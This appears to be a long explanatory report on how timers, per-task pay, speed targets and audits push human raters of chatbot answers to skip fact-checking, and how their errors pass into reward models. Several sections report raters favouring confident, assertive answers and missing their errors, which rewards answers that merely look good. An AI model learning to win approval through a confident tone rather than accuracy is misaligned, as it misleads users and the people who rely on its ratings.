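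Another option is to check only the claims that directly answer the question. An answer with 20 claims would have about five of these, and the rater could read it and check them in seven minutes. Errors in these claims usually matter most to the user. However, the rater would miss most of the errors. Only 70 of the 250 false claims in Niwa and colleagues' collection answered the question directly. About 22% of both the direct and the supplementary claims were false, excluding claims that the annotators couldn't settle.

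### Harder tasks than the example

Many rating tasks require raters to compare two answers, which roughly doubles the work. Two 500-word answers contain 40 claims and take four minutes to read, so a rater with a three-minute limit couldn't finish reading them. A 15-minute limit leaves time for 11 checks. If one of the 40 claims is false, the rater has about a 28% chance of catching it, compared with 65% under a 30-minute limit. The GlobalLogic rater's timer fell from 30 minutes to 15, which would have cut her chance of catching the error by more than half if her tasks were like this one.

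Checking two answers to the same question may take less than twice as long as checking one. The answers often repeat some of the same claims, so one lookup can check a claim for both. Comparing them can also help the rater decide what to check, because if they give different dates for the same event, at least one is wrong. Comparing doesn't help when both answers contain the same mistake, which could easily happen if they came from the same chatbot.

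Claims about unfamiliar subjects also take longer to check. Jackson-Artis, the writer who worked on Google's shopping search, was assigned one day to enter details about chemotherapy options for bladder cancer, which she knew little about. If an unfamiliar subject doubles the time per check to two minutes, a rater with a single answer and a 15-minute limit can make six checks instead of 13, and the chance of catching one false claim falls from 65% to 30%. The doubling is a guess, and the actual increase would vary a lot with the rater and the subject.

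A check can also be inconclusive. Niwa and colleagues' annotators couldn't tell whether a claim was true in 29% of cases, although nearly every claim came with pages to read. If 30% of the checks on false claims in the 20-claim example were inconclusive, checking every claim would catch a single error only 70% of the time, and checking under a 15-minute limit would catch it about 46% of the time instead of 65%. More time to read the same pages wouldn't help much, but time to look for better ones might.

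Raters can also be wrong to treat a claim as false because a search didn't find it. Min and colleagues took 30 of ChatGPT's claims about little-known people that Wikipedia didn't support, searched the rest of the web, and found support for three. When two fact-checkers checked the same biography against the same source, they gave the same verdict on 88% to 96% of claims, depending on which model had written the biography. About a fifth of the disagreements that the team examined came from plain mistakes. Most of the others were about how to read the claim or the evidence, such as whether someone who produced a single music video counts as a producer.

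## How people judge truth when time is short

Raters who run out of time still have to judge the claims they didn't check. They can go by what they remember and how the answer sounds. Psychologists have measured how well people judge truth this way under time limits, mostly with news headlines. Other researchers have measured which features of an answer sway raters who don't look things up.

### How accuracy grows with time

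People who answer faster tend to make more mistakes, a pattern that psychologists call the speed-accuracy trade-off. One common explanation is the drift-diffusion model, which treats a choice between two options, such as true and false, as a running total of small pieces of evidence. Some pieces point the wrong way, but on average they favour one option. The person answers when the total reaches a threshold for either option. Someone in a hurry sets the thresholds closer to the starting point, which makes answers faster but also makes a few misleading pieces at the start more likely to decide the answer.

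A deadline cuts the process short in a similar way. In the simplest version there are no thresholds, and the person collects evidence until the deadline and picks whichever option is ahead. The chance of a correct answer after t seconds is:

P(correct) = Φ(v√t / s)

Here v is the average rate at which evidence builds up for the correct option, s is the amount of noise, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. After t seconds, the total evidence averages vt, with a spread of s√t. The answer is correct if the total is above zero, and how often that happens depends only on the average divided by the spread, which is v√t / s.

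If v/s is 0.5, the person is right 69% of the time after one second, 84% after four, 93% after nine and 98% after 16. Going from one second to four adds 15 percentage points, while going from nine to 16 adds only four or five. A time limit therefore reduces accuracy much more if it falls early in the process than if it falls late.

This account suits tasks in which people have all the evidence in front of them, such as deciding whether two photographs show the same face. *Matching Faces Against the Clock* reports an experiment on this task in which people were less accurate with a target time of one second than with two or four seconds.

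The model also suits judgments from memory, because relevant facts can come to mind one after another. It fits searches much less well. A rater who has never read about a drug has no evidence about its correct dose, so v is zero and the formula gives 50%, however long the rater thinks. If the rater looks the dose up, nearly all the evidence arrives at once, when the rater reads the sentence that answers the question. If the search takes 90 seconds, a limit of 80 seconds removes nearly all the benefit, and cutting the limit to 40 does little extra harm. Accuracy rises in steps, one for each completed lookup, rather than smoothly.

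Evidence can also favor the wrong judgment, as when a false answer sounds right. If v/s is −0.5, the formula predicts that a rater will be right 31% of the time after one second and only 16% after four, so thinking for longer without checking would make the rater less accurate. In the headline experiments, however, people did better on average with more time.

### Headlines against the clock

In *Fake news, fast and slow*, Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020) recruited 1,012 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small online jobs, and showed each of them 16 political headlines from social media, half of them false. In the main condition, participants judged each headline twice. They first had seven seconds, about the average time it took to read a headline, to say whether it was accurate, while also remembering a pattern of five dots. Then they saw the headline again, with no time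 limit and no dots, and could change their answer. A separate group judged each headline once, with as much time as they liked.

People believed more of the false headlines in their quick first answers than in their second ones, while their belief in true headlines hardly changed. In a pre-test of 623 people using politically neutral headlines, extra time also helped them tell true from false. People who answered only once, without being hurried, also judged headlines more accurately than those giving quick answers, so the improvement didn't come only from seeing a headline twice. In that comparison, unlike the first, hurried people also rejected more of the true headlines that clashed with their politics.

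The dots make it hard to say how much of the effect came from time. *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2022) left them out. Its 760 American participants each judged 32 headlines, half of them false, and earned five pence for every correct answer. About half of the participants had six seconds per headline, and the rest had no limit. The limit was mild, since people in a pilot study with no limit took a median of 6.9 seconds.

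Participants were right 72.7% of the time without the time limit and 69.6% with it, or about one extra mistake per person over the 32 headlines. Accuracy can drop because people get worse at telling true from false or because they lean more towards one answer, so Sultan and colleagues measured the two separately. People's ability to tell true from false fell by nearly a fifth under the time limit. Both groups leaned towards answering "false", and the limit didn't change that. Hurried people therefore accepted more false headlines and rejected more true ones.

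The two experiments disagree about true headlines, and the memory task is one possible reason. The disagreement matters for feedback data because if hurry mainly makes people believe false claims, adding more hurried raters won't correct the error. If hurry causes mistakes in both directions, some may cancel when a developer combines several ratings, but only if different raters make different mistakes. Sultan and colleagues' result is an average over many headlines, so some false headlines could still have fooled almost everyone.

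*AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment* (Shevchenko, Buchanan and Reips, 2026) reports a more recent experiment, in which 110 students received news items on their phones three times a day for two weeks. Each item was the original, a paraphrase by GPT-4 or a version in which GPT-4 had inserted misinformation. In half of the conditions the item disappeared after seven seconds, and in the other half it stayed on the screen next to the questions. Students rated each item's accuracy from 1 to 5, with no time limit on the rating itself.

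The seven-second limit raised the ratings of false items by 0.22 points and didn't significantly change those of true items. True items scored about 1.1 points higher than false ones without the limit and about 0.8 points higher with it. This agrees with Bago and colleagues' main result, even though participants in this study didn't have to remember dots. The result also suggests that people who have too little time to read an item can't make up for it with extra time to think. Most participants were women studying at one German university, so the size of the effect may differ for professional raters.

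None of these experiments used chatbot answers. The texts were at most a few sentences long, and the time limits were six or seven seconds. One RLHF experiment gave people three or ten minutes to evaluate model answers, but it was designed to study training, not to compare time limits.

Time pressure could affect raters more than it affected the people judging headlines, who would have looked up little even without a limit. When Sultan and colleagues set no limit, people answered 98% of the headlines within a minute. The three-point drop therefore comes mostly from having a few seconds less to think. A rater whose limit falls from 15 minutes to five loses time they could have used to find evidence.

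### Ratings that improved under a limit

Time limits don't always make ratings worse. In *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments*, Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues (2016) paid crowd workers to judge how relevant a document was to a search topic, and compared their judgments with those of trained assessors. They reported that time limits improved quality, and that 25 to 30 seconds per document gave the best results.

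Maddalena's doctoral thesis, *Crowdsourcing Relevance*, describes the four experiments in detail. In the first, workers in the United States and India had no time limit. They took a median of 13 seconds per judgment, and most of the best judgments took between five and 50 seconds. The quickest and slowest judgments were worse. Maddalena suggests that too much time may encourage distraction or attract lazy workers.

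The second experiment tried limits of 30, 15, 7 and 3 seconds, and the two shortest were usually too short. The third gave workers up to 15 or 30 seconds on the same documents as the first, which makes it the fairest test of a maximum time. In the fourth, each document stayed on the screen for a fixed time, between 6 and 50 seconds, and workers couldn't move on early. The table shows the workers' agreement with the assessors' four-level labels, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

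| Time per document | US workers | Indian workers |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Up to 15 seconds | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Up to 30 seconds | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Exactly 30 seconds | 0.61 | 0.50 |

Setting a maximum time made almost no difference to this measure. The only large gain was among American workers who had to look at each document for exactly 30 seconds. Without a limit, three quarters of the American workers' judgments took about 27 seconds or less, so the fixed time lengthened most judgments. The gain may have come more from requiring a minimum time than from setting a maximum.

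The figure of 25 to 30 seconds also depends on a limit on total viewing time. In the fourth experiment, Maddalena fixed that total at 150 seconds per document, so 25 workers could each see a document for six seconds, but only three could see it for 50 seconds. The best time was therefore a compromise between having more workers and giving each one longer. When he compared three workers at every duration, quality rose until 30 seconds and then levelled off.

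These results may not apply to judgments of truth, because workers can judge relevance from the page alone. One of the topics was carbon monoxide poisoning. A worker can skim an article for 30 seconds and see whether it covers that subject, but most would need another source to check whether it lists the right symptoms. A time limit also cuts off different behavior in the two tasks. Someone who spends three minutes on a relevance judgment may well have wandered off, while a worker who takes that long over a factual claim may be looking it up.

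Maddalena warns that time limits may suit general topics better than technical ones. Agreement was clearly lower on carbon monoxide poisoning and eye damage from ultraviolet light than on the other topics. Those workers only had to judge relevance.

The findings probably carry over to the parts of a chatbot rating that a rater can judge from the page, such as format and relevance. A developer that tested a shorter time limit on those qualities might find no loss, or even a gain, and conclude that the limit was harmless. The loss in factual accuracy would show up only if someone compared the ratings with checked facts.

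### What raters go by when they don't check

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether the tone of an answer affects how many factual errors raters notice. They had language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to sound assertive or cautious, or to use complex or simple language. Crowd workers then marked whether each answer contained a factual error, along with six other kinds of fault. The researchers also checked a sample of about 60 answers in each style themselves.

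| Style of the answers | Share with a factual error, according to raters | Share according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |

The raters missed most of the errors in ordinary answers, which were written without a special instruction, and nearly all of the errors in assertive ones. If every error they marked was real, they caught about 21% of the faulty ordinary answers, 9% of the assertive ones and 57% of the cautious ones. These rates are rough because the researchers checked only some of the answers, and they concede that their checks weren't strictly unbiased. But chance is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as the one between 2.2% and 24.6%.

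Raters judged the cautious answers most harshly relative to their quality, marking more errors in them than in ordinary answers, although the researchers found fewer. Hosking and colleagues think the cautious answers had fewer errors partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

Raters marked about as many factual errors in answers written in complex language as in simpler ones, but gave the complex answers slightly higher scores for overall quality. The researchers had expected a larger effect because they thought complex language might make an answer seem more knowledgeable.

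Raters also gave longer answers higher overall scores, up to the point where the answers began to repeat themselves. A longer answer usually contains more claims that could be wrong, so a rater who prefers length and doesn't check may be choosing the answer with more errors. The raters marked factual errors more often in the shortest and longest answers, so they didn't simply assume that a long answer was correct.

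A general impression of quality can also affect judgments of accuracy. As a test of attention, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters an answer that a model had written for a different prompt. The instructions told raters to judge the facts regardless of the request, so irrelevance alone shouldn't have counted as a factual error. Raters still marked these answers as factually wrong more often. The researchers suspect that people judge the whole answer first and then read errors into the bad ones. If the reverse also happens, raters would miss errors in polished answers, but the test didn't cover that case.

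Factual errors had little effect on judgments of quality, even when raters noticed them. A separate group scored the same answers for overall quality, using whatever criteria they liked, and factual errors lowered those scores far less than refusals to answer did. Quality scores rose with assertiveness scores (a correlation of 0.68), although the researchers couldn't tell which caused the other.

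The raters spent little time on each pair of answers, apparently by choice. Hosking and colleagues describe no timer, and their instructions told raters to check facts with Wikipedia or Google. Raters earned 60 pence per pair, and their median pay was more than 13 pounds an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes. In that time a rater had to read the prompt and both answers, look for seven kinds of fault in each, and score their quality, so few can have looked up more than one or two claims.

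Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, isolated the effect of confident wording by leaving out the answer. They asked 25 people difficult questions about capital cities and showed them only the opening words of a chatbot's reply, such as "I'm certain it's" or "I think it's". Participants chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer later. They relied on nearly 90% of replies with confident openings, and nearly 90% of those with plain openings that expressed neither certainty nor doubt, such as "The answer is". When the opening was hedged, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time.

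Zhou and colleagues didn't compare time limits. Time pressure is a poor explanation for the result because participants only had to say they would look something up later, so choosing to check took no longer than choosing to trust.

In a second version of the game, 25 other people saw complete answers. They gained points for relying on correct answers and lost points for relying on wrong ones. Early on, the chatbot sometimes gave confident but wrong answers, and participants relied on these 73% of the time, even though they learned the result after every round.

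Feedback data show a weaker version of the same preference. Zhou and colleagues examined four public datasets, one of them synthetic, that developers have used to train reward models. Hedged wording appeared in 5.0% of the rejected texts and 4.5% of the chosen ones. In direct comparisons, hedged texts won 9% less often than plain ones. Plain texts also did slightly better than texts worded to stress certainty, so Zhou and colleagues conclude that the raters were biased against uncertainty, not in favour of certainty. They didn't examine how long the raters had spent on each comparison, or whether the hedged texts were less accurate.

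This seems to conflict with Hosking and colleagues' finding that an assertive tone makes raters miss errors, but the two studies measured different things. Zhou and colleagues counted particular phrases and checked which text raters preferred, while Hosking and colleagues changed the tone of whole answers and checked whether raters noticed mistakes. An answer can sound authoritative without using a phrase like "I'm certain". Both studies found that people are more suspicious of answers that express doubt.

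### Whether more time would change what raters rely on

These findings are a reason to doubt that time pressure causes inaccurate ratings. If raters without a time limit also trust assertive answers and distrust hedged ones, giving raters more time might not make their ratings more accurate.

The headline experiments support part of the objection. Participants in Sultan and colleagues' study were more likely to call a headline true if it suited their politics, and a time limit did not change this bias. They were also much more likely to believe a headline they recognised, but the time limit slightly weakened that tendency. Bago and colleagues found the same political bias in quick answers as in slow ones. Time pressure made people worse at telling true headlines from false ones, but it did not make them rely more on politics or recognition.

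Neither experiment varied how assertive the headlines were, and Hosking and colleagues varied tone but not time. More time might make raters less swayed by a confident tone, even though it doesn't change their political bias. Hosking and colleagues' data provide slight evidence for this. Raters who went through the list of possible errors before scoring an answer gave overall scores that matched those errors more closely than other raters' scores did. The researchers thought this was because the list drew attention to the errors. But these raters also earned twice as much per pair as those who only gave a score, at a similar hourly rate, so they probably spent longer on each pair.

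Extra time helps mainly by letting raters look things up, but the objection treats it only as time to think. How much it helps depends on how many raters would check. Suppose raters who go by tone and general impression accept 80% of wrong answers, and raters who check accept only 10%. Under a limit too short for checking, raters accept 80% of wrong answers. If the limit is lifted and 30% of raters start to check, that rate falls to 59%. If only 5% do, it falls to 76.5%, and the developer has paid for a lot of extra time for a small improvement.

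These numbers are invented, and the true share of raters who would check probably varies widely between jobs. Jackson-Artis, the GlobalLogic writer, spent an hour on one task when she had no timer. Hosking and colleagues' crowd workers, who earned a fixed amount per pair of answers, typically spent less than three minutes on each pair.

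## How pay and monitoring reward speed

Raters who have time to check facts may still not do so if checking lowers their pay or puts their jobs at risk. Some ways of paying and monitoring raters discourage checking much more than others.

### What an extra minute costs the rater

A Telus worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity about a job checking whether YouTube videos broke the rules. A video could be three hours long, but Telus allowed five minutes for it, and a worker who took ten minutes got paid for five. At the survey's median wage of $15 an hour, five minutes' work pays $1.25. Under the same rule, a rater who spent 15 minutes checking a chatbot's answer would still get $1.25, or $5 an hour.

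The table compares this kind of cap with other pay rules. Under each rule, a rater who takes exactly five minutes per task earns $15 an hour.

| Minutes per task | Paid for all time worked | $1.25 per task | Paid by the minute, up to five minutes | Unpaid if over five minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $15 | $25 | $15 | $15 |
| 5 | $15 | $15 | $15 | $15 |
| 10 | $15 | $7.50 | $7.50 | $0 |
| 15 | $15 | $5 | $5 | $0 |

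Pay per task rewards raters for finishing early, so it discourages even checks that would take less than five minutes. A cap of five paid minutes per task discourages only the checks that would run past the cap. But if an employer pays the full five minutes to raters who finish sooner, the cap has the same effect as pay per task.

These figures assume that another task is always ready. In the survey, 66% of respondents spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for it. When no other task is available, a rater who goes over the cap gives up free time but no earnings from other tasks.

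Work became scarce for Victoria, the freelancer Bianet interviewed. Other workers claimed new tasks within seconds, and her paid time fell from 20 hours a week to three hours over her last two weeks. She billed by the hour, so the shortage gave her a reason to use all the time allowed on each task. But the client withheld pay for work that ran over the limit, which gave her a strong reason to finish within it.

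Tasks that expire unpaid carry a bigger risk. A former Outlier worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that on some projects a task disappeared after an hour and the worker wasn't paid for it. Another project gave workers two hours to make an AI system fail, and those who didn't succeed weren't paid for that time.

AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes a less strict time limit, under which Outlier workers who needed more time could continue at a reduced rate. On some projects, they were paid nothing if the extra time ran out. One American teacher spent two hours reworking a document in which the system had flagged two problems. The teacher fixed one, couldn't find the other, and faced getting no pay. Outlier replied to AlgorithmWatch but didn't answer its specific questions.

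Suppose a task pays $15 only if it is submitted within an hour, and the rater notices a doubtful claim after 55 minutes. If checking the claim brings a 20% risk of missing the deadline, the check costs the rater $3 on average, or 12 minutes' pay. If the rater had noticed the claim after 20 minutes, checking it would have carried almost no risk.

For *Quantifying the Invisible Labor in Crowd Work* (2021), Toxtli, Suri and Savage recorded the activity of 100 Mechanical Turk workers for a week. Unpaid activities took up a third of the workers' time and cut their median hourly wage from $3.76 to $2.83. Expired tasks took more time than any other unpaid activity, though the median was 4.5 minutes a day. The time limits may affect many more tasks than the ones that expire, because workers can rush to avoid losing pay.

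### Speed scores and the fear of losing work

Employers can also penalise slow raters without changing the pay for a task. A Digitive worker who rated for Google projects called the AET "the almighty driver", especially during layoffs. The worker never knew whether their times were average or among the fastest, and that uncertainty gives a rater a reason to keep speeding up.

Vendors' worries about losing contracts can add to this pressure. According to another Digitive worker, the manager of Google rating projects who demanded faster times also warned workers that they would lose their jobs if they did not work faster.

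If a vendor recalculates the AET from raters' recorded times, raters who hurry also make the target harder for everyone. For example, if all raters take six minutes and half of them then cut their time to four, the average falls to five, and the other half are now too slow even though they haven't changed how they work. The workers' accounts don't show whether vendors set AETs this way.

Losing access to work costs a worker far more than losing the pay for one task. In the survey, 31% of respondents said an employer had suspended them, and 88% of those received no pay during the suspension. Outlier suspended one former worker for three months. A worker with the survey's median of 29 paid hours a week would lose about $5,650 in that time, roughly the pay for 4,500 tasks at $1.25 each.

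Employers can also suspend people for inaccurate work, so the threat of suspension doesn't have to favour speed. On Victoria's project, workers worried openly that a single poorly rated task could end their contracts. But only 14% of the survey's respondents said their employer's standards were completely clear. Raters can see the timer even when they don't know how their employer judges accuracy, so the threat may still push them to work faster.

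### The multitask argument

In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed jobs with several parts, some of which the employer can measure much better than others. If the parts compete for the worker's time, paying more for the measurable part draws effort away from the rest. Rating has this problem because speed is much easier to measure than accuracy.

A simple version of the argument shows when a rater will check an answer. Suppose the rater gets p dollars per task, needs b minutes to read the answer and fill in the form, and needs another c minutes to check the facts. Suppose too that submitting a careful rating is worth an extra g dollars to the rater, out of pride or because it makes dismissal less likely. Without checking, the rater gains p every b minutes. With checking, the rater gains p + g every b + c minutes. Checking is therefore worthwhile only if:

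(p + g) / (b + c) > p / b

This simplifies to g > pc/b. The right-hand side is the money the rater could have earned in those c minutes by doing other tasks without checking them.

If rating an answer takes three minutes and checking its facts takes another three, a rater paid per task gives up one task's pay for each check. A rater who values accuracy at one dollar per answer will therefore check when the pay is 50 cents per task, but not when it is $1.25. The higher rate makes the ratings less accurate even though the rater cares just as much about accuracy. Under an hourly wage with no speed target, checking doesn't reduce earnings, so the rater checks even if they place only a small value on accuracy.

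Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer who can't measure an important part of a job may do better to weaken or remove the incentives for the other parts. This relies on workers caring at least a little about quality. If they don't care at all, even an hourly wage gives them no reason to check an answer's facts.

### Experiments on paying crowd workers

The experiments support the multitask argument only in part. *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Suri and colleagues, 2015) describes a 2009 study by Winter Mason and Duncan Watts in which higher pay led people on Mechanical Turk to complete more tasks but not to do them better. The argument predicts that quality would fall, but it didn't. Mason and Watts also found that paying by quota produced better work for less money than an equivalent piece rate, so the form of payment mattered more than the amount.

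Ho and colleagues tested whether paying for accuracy improves it. They asked 1,000 people on Mechanical Turk to proofread articles of 500 to 700 words, to which the researchers had added 20 typos. They offered everyone 50 cents, and offered some workers another dollar for finding at least 75% of the typos that other workers found. Workers offered the bonus found 1.3 more typos on average than those who weren't.

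Giving all workers the extra dollar regardless of what they found worked equally well but cost more. Workers received $1.50 each, compared with an average of $0.97 when they had to earn the bonus. Each additional typo found therefore cost about 77 cents with the unconditional bonus and 36 cents with the conditional one.

The fear of rejection had a similar effect. On Mechanical Turk, a client can refuse to pay for bad work, which also damages the worker's reputation. People without a bonus found 1.5 fewer typos when Ho and colleagues told them that finding just one would guarantee their pay. Employers who guarantee pay may therefore lose some accuracy, even if the guarantee makes workers less hurried.

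The accuracy bonus helped only on tasks where slower workers did better. It helped in proofreading, where each extra minute was associated with 0.42 more typos found, and in spotting differences between pictures. It had little or no effect on copying handwriting or transcribing speech, where slower workers weren't significantly more accurate. Workers already got 95% of the handwritten words right without a bonus, so they had little room to improve. They got only 75% of the spoken words right, but the speakers had strong accents, and listening for longer apparently didn't help.

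Extra time probably helps a rater check a date, as it does with proofreading, because a rater who keeps looking will often find it. It may not help much with judging a proof in advanced mathematics or transcribing an unfamiliar accent, since a few more minutes can't make up for not understanding the material.

Bonus size also mattered in Ho and colleagues' study, where a five-cent bonus made little difference but each extra dollar was associated with 1.4 more typos found. Yin and colleagues, in *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets*, found no effect of bonus size alone. But when workers did two similar tasks in a row, their effort and the quality of their work rose if the bonus went up for the second task and fell if it went down. This suggests that cutting raters' pay partway through a project could do more harm than starting with the lower rate,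 although the experiment changed bonuses for good work, not time limits.

Mao, Kamar and colleagues came closer to testing the multitask argument in *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay*. They compared volunteers with workers on several payment schemes and concluded that financial incentives can speed up work but lower its quality.

Ho and colleagues' bonus would be hard to use for chatbot ratings. They could measure proofreading quality because they had planted the typos themselves, but a developer usually doesn't know which claims in a new answer are false, which is why it needs raters to find them.

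### What gold questions and audits catch

Employers can partly measure a rater's accuracy by mixing gold questions, which have known answers, into the ordinary tasks. *Crowd Worker Strategies in Relevance Judgment Tasks* (Han, Maddalena and colleagues, 2020) names gold questions and the combining of several workers' answers as the main ways to check crowd work. A Telus worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that his employer used quality control tasks to rate workers every week. These checks work best when raters can't tell which tasks are tests, because otherwise they could answer the tests carefully and rush the rest.

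Gold questions easily catch people who choose at random. If a test has 20 comparisons between two answers and the pass mark is 16, a random chooser passes only 0.6% of the time.

Accuracy tests are much worse at catching raters who read the answers but never look anything up. Suppose a careful reader can get 18 of 20 questions right without searching. If that reader guesses on the other two, with a 50% chance of getting each right, the average score will be 95%. One GlobalLogic worker in Texas said raters had to reach 97% accuracy. On a 20-question test, that would require a perfect score, which a rater who never searches would still get a quarter of the time.

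Employers could include more questions that require a search, but someone has to write them and check the official answers. Those answers can also become outdated, and then a rater who looks up the current answer fails the question, while one who remembers the old answer passes.

A reviewer who audits a rating can easily notice a missing explanation or a score that contradicts the written comments. But the reviewer has to check the facts to find a factual error that the rater missed. If an employer audits 5% of five-minute ratings and allows 15 minutes for each audit, the audits add 15% to the labour.

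Even rare audits could deter careless work if the penalty were large enough. Suppose a rater skips a check and saves four minutes, worth $1 at $15 an hour. Suppose also that skipping leads to a wrong rating 10% of the time, and that reviewers re-check 5% of ratings and spot every mistake. The chance of getting caught is then 0.5%, so the penalty would have to exceed $200 to outweigh the dollar saved. At the survey's median pay and hours, a week's suspension would cost a rater $435. The deterrent works only if raters believe that reviewers check facts, and the chance of getting caught falls if reviewers are also in a hurry.

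Reviewers can also mark down correct work. A former Outlier worker with expertise in business said that a reviewer without that expertise had rejected their answer. The worker said that instead of dealing with an appeal, managers often recommended doing more tasks to raise the average score, which may help the worker's score but doesn't correct the rating.

### When hurried raters agree

Employers can avoid writing gold questions by comparing raters with each other. In *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters*, Aaron Shaw, John Horton and Daniel Chen compared ways of motivating people on Mechanical Turk. Workers did best when their pay depended on anticipating what other workers would answer. A penalty for disagreeing with others added almost half a correct answer to an average of 2.08, according to the researchers' summary quoted in Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives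 in crowdsourced work* (2011).

Rewarding agreement among raters can improve accuracy when the rating most people would give is usually right, but it can reduce accuracy when raters rely on the same misleading feature of an answer, such as a confident tone.

Suppose a true but hesitant answer appears next to a false but confident one, and 80% of hurried raters choose the false one. If they choose independently, two raters will agree 68% of the time, and 94% of those agreements will be wrong. If 80% had chosen the true answer instead, the agreement rate would be the same, but 94% of the agreements would be right. An employer who sees only the agreement rate therefore can't tell whether the raters are mostly right or mostly wrong.

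A rater who checks the facts and chooses the true answer will agree with a hurried colleague only 20% of the time, compared with 80% for a rater who goes by tone. If the employer pays for agreement or suspends people for disagreeing, the careful rater spends longer on the task and earns less because they chose the true answer.

### Raters who use AI or choose at random

Some ways of working faster don't reduce accuracy. Han and colleagues found that crowd workers who judged the relevance of documents often used shortcuts that sped up their work and raised their hourly pay. Someone who monitors only speed can't tell whether a rater has learned keyboard shortcuts or stopped checking facts.

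Handing the work to a chatbot is a more serious shortcut. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid people on Mechanical Turk a dollar each to summarise medical abstracts. They used a program trained to recognise ChatGPT's summaries, and estimated that workers had used language models for 33% to 46% of the 46 summaries.

That sample was small, but Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, found a similar rate of language model use, about a third, among 168 workers on another platform, Prolific. In a further experiment with 720 people, the estimated rate was 27.6% among workers with no restrictions and about 16% among those who were asked not to use language models and for whom copying the text was made difficult. Of 31 workers who left especially clear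 signs of using a model, such as an implausibly fast finish or stray text from ChatGPT's website, only 11 said they had used one.

These figures are old, and they come from a writing task. A rater who only has to click on the better answer saves no typing by asking a chatbot, but could save a lot of reading. Writing a justification for a rating is more like writing the summaries in these experiments.

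More recently, Cox spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects in September 2026. Two said people had lost their jobs for using AI. One said this happened "all the time". Another admitted using AI and shared what they described as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, which employed two of the three, said its contracts forbid using language models to complete projects and that it removes anyone it confirms has done so. These accounts don't show what share of OpenAI's ratings came from AI.

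Cox doesn't report that time limits led these contractors to use AI. The contractor with the termination letter said they needed "a little boost" and got no joy from the work. Boredom or the chance to earn more could lead people to use AI even without a deadline.

Reviewers on these projects look for AI use by eye, because an internal document bans detection software as unreliable. The warning signs include repetitive words, too many em dashes and very fast work. If a project also has an AET, a rater can get into trouble for being too fast or too slow. A rater could copy an AI's verdict and wait a few minutes before submitting it, which would make the time record look like evidence of careful checking.

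A chatbot that searches the web might catch errors that a hurried rater would miss, so using AI doesn't always make a rating less accurate. In Veselovsky and colleagues' 720-person experiment, the summaries that seemed to come from AI kept more of the key terms from the original abstracts than the human ones (40% against 31%), but they were also more alike. If many raters consult the same chatbot, they may all accept the same false claim, and their agreement will make it look correct.

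A fourth contractor, who had worked on models for various AI companies, told Cox they had ignored the answers and chosen at random, or deliberately chosen the worst one. This person wanted to sabotage the models, so more time wouldn't have helped. If 5% of ratings are random choices between two answers, about half of those, or 2.5% of all ratings, will be wrong. If raters deliberately choose the worse answer in 5% of cases, and can tell which one it is, all 5% will be wrong. The contractor doubted that the sabotage made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating the same results.

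### Why employers use timers

The most obvious reason for a time limit is cost. At $15 an hour, a million ratings cost $1.25 million if each takes five minutes and $3.75 million if each takes 15. A developer might reasonably choose the cheaper ratings if they concern tone or format, or if it plans to check the facts separately.

Timers also limit payment for idle time. Raters often work from home, where a manager can't see whether they are checking a fact or taking a break. If an employer pays $15 an hour with no time limit per task, a rater who leaves a five-minute task open for 45 minutes costs an extra $10. Expired tasks also return to the queue, so someone else can finish them.

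People can also commit fraud by opening several accounts, submitting random answers or handing the work to a chatbot. Time records help employers notice work submitted faster than anyone could have done it. In Ho and colleagues' experiment, people worked less carefully when they knew that almost any effort would be enough to be paid, which gives employers a reason not to guarantee payment for every submission.

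Screenshots can be a more intrusive alternative to timers because they reveal much more about a worker, although some employers use both. Bianet reports that Scale AI, which owns Outlier, agreed in April 2026 to a $12.5 million settlement over complaints that included invasive screen monitoring and unpaid waiting time.

These are good reasons to have some limit, but they don't justify one shorter than a careful check takes. If careful raters almost always finish a task within 15 minutes, a 30-minute limit would still stop anyone from billing a whole afternoon to it. Cutting the limit to five minutes would save more money, but mostly by taking away time careful raters would have used.

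## How rating errors enter the reward model

Preference labels don't show whether they are correct, so a reward model learns from careless and careful ones in the same way. The damage depends on whether the mistakes are random or tend to favour answers that merely look good.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Reward models commonly use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by comparing them in pairs. Each answer has a score, and the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

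P(A beats B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

Here x is the prompt and r(x, A) is the score of answer A to that prompt. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) turns any number into a probability. A wins 50% of the time if the scores are equal, 73% if it is one point ahead, and 88% if it is two points ahead.

The developer knows which answer the rater chose, and has to find scores that fit the choices. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, writes the loss for one label, which is the quantity that training tries to make small, as:

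loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

The chosen answer is y_w (w for winner) and the rejected one is y_l (l for loser). The loss is 0.13 if the reward model scores the chosen answer two points above the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores it two points below.

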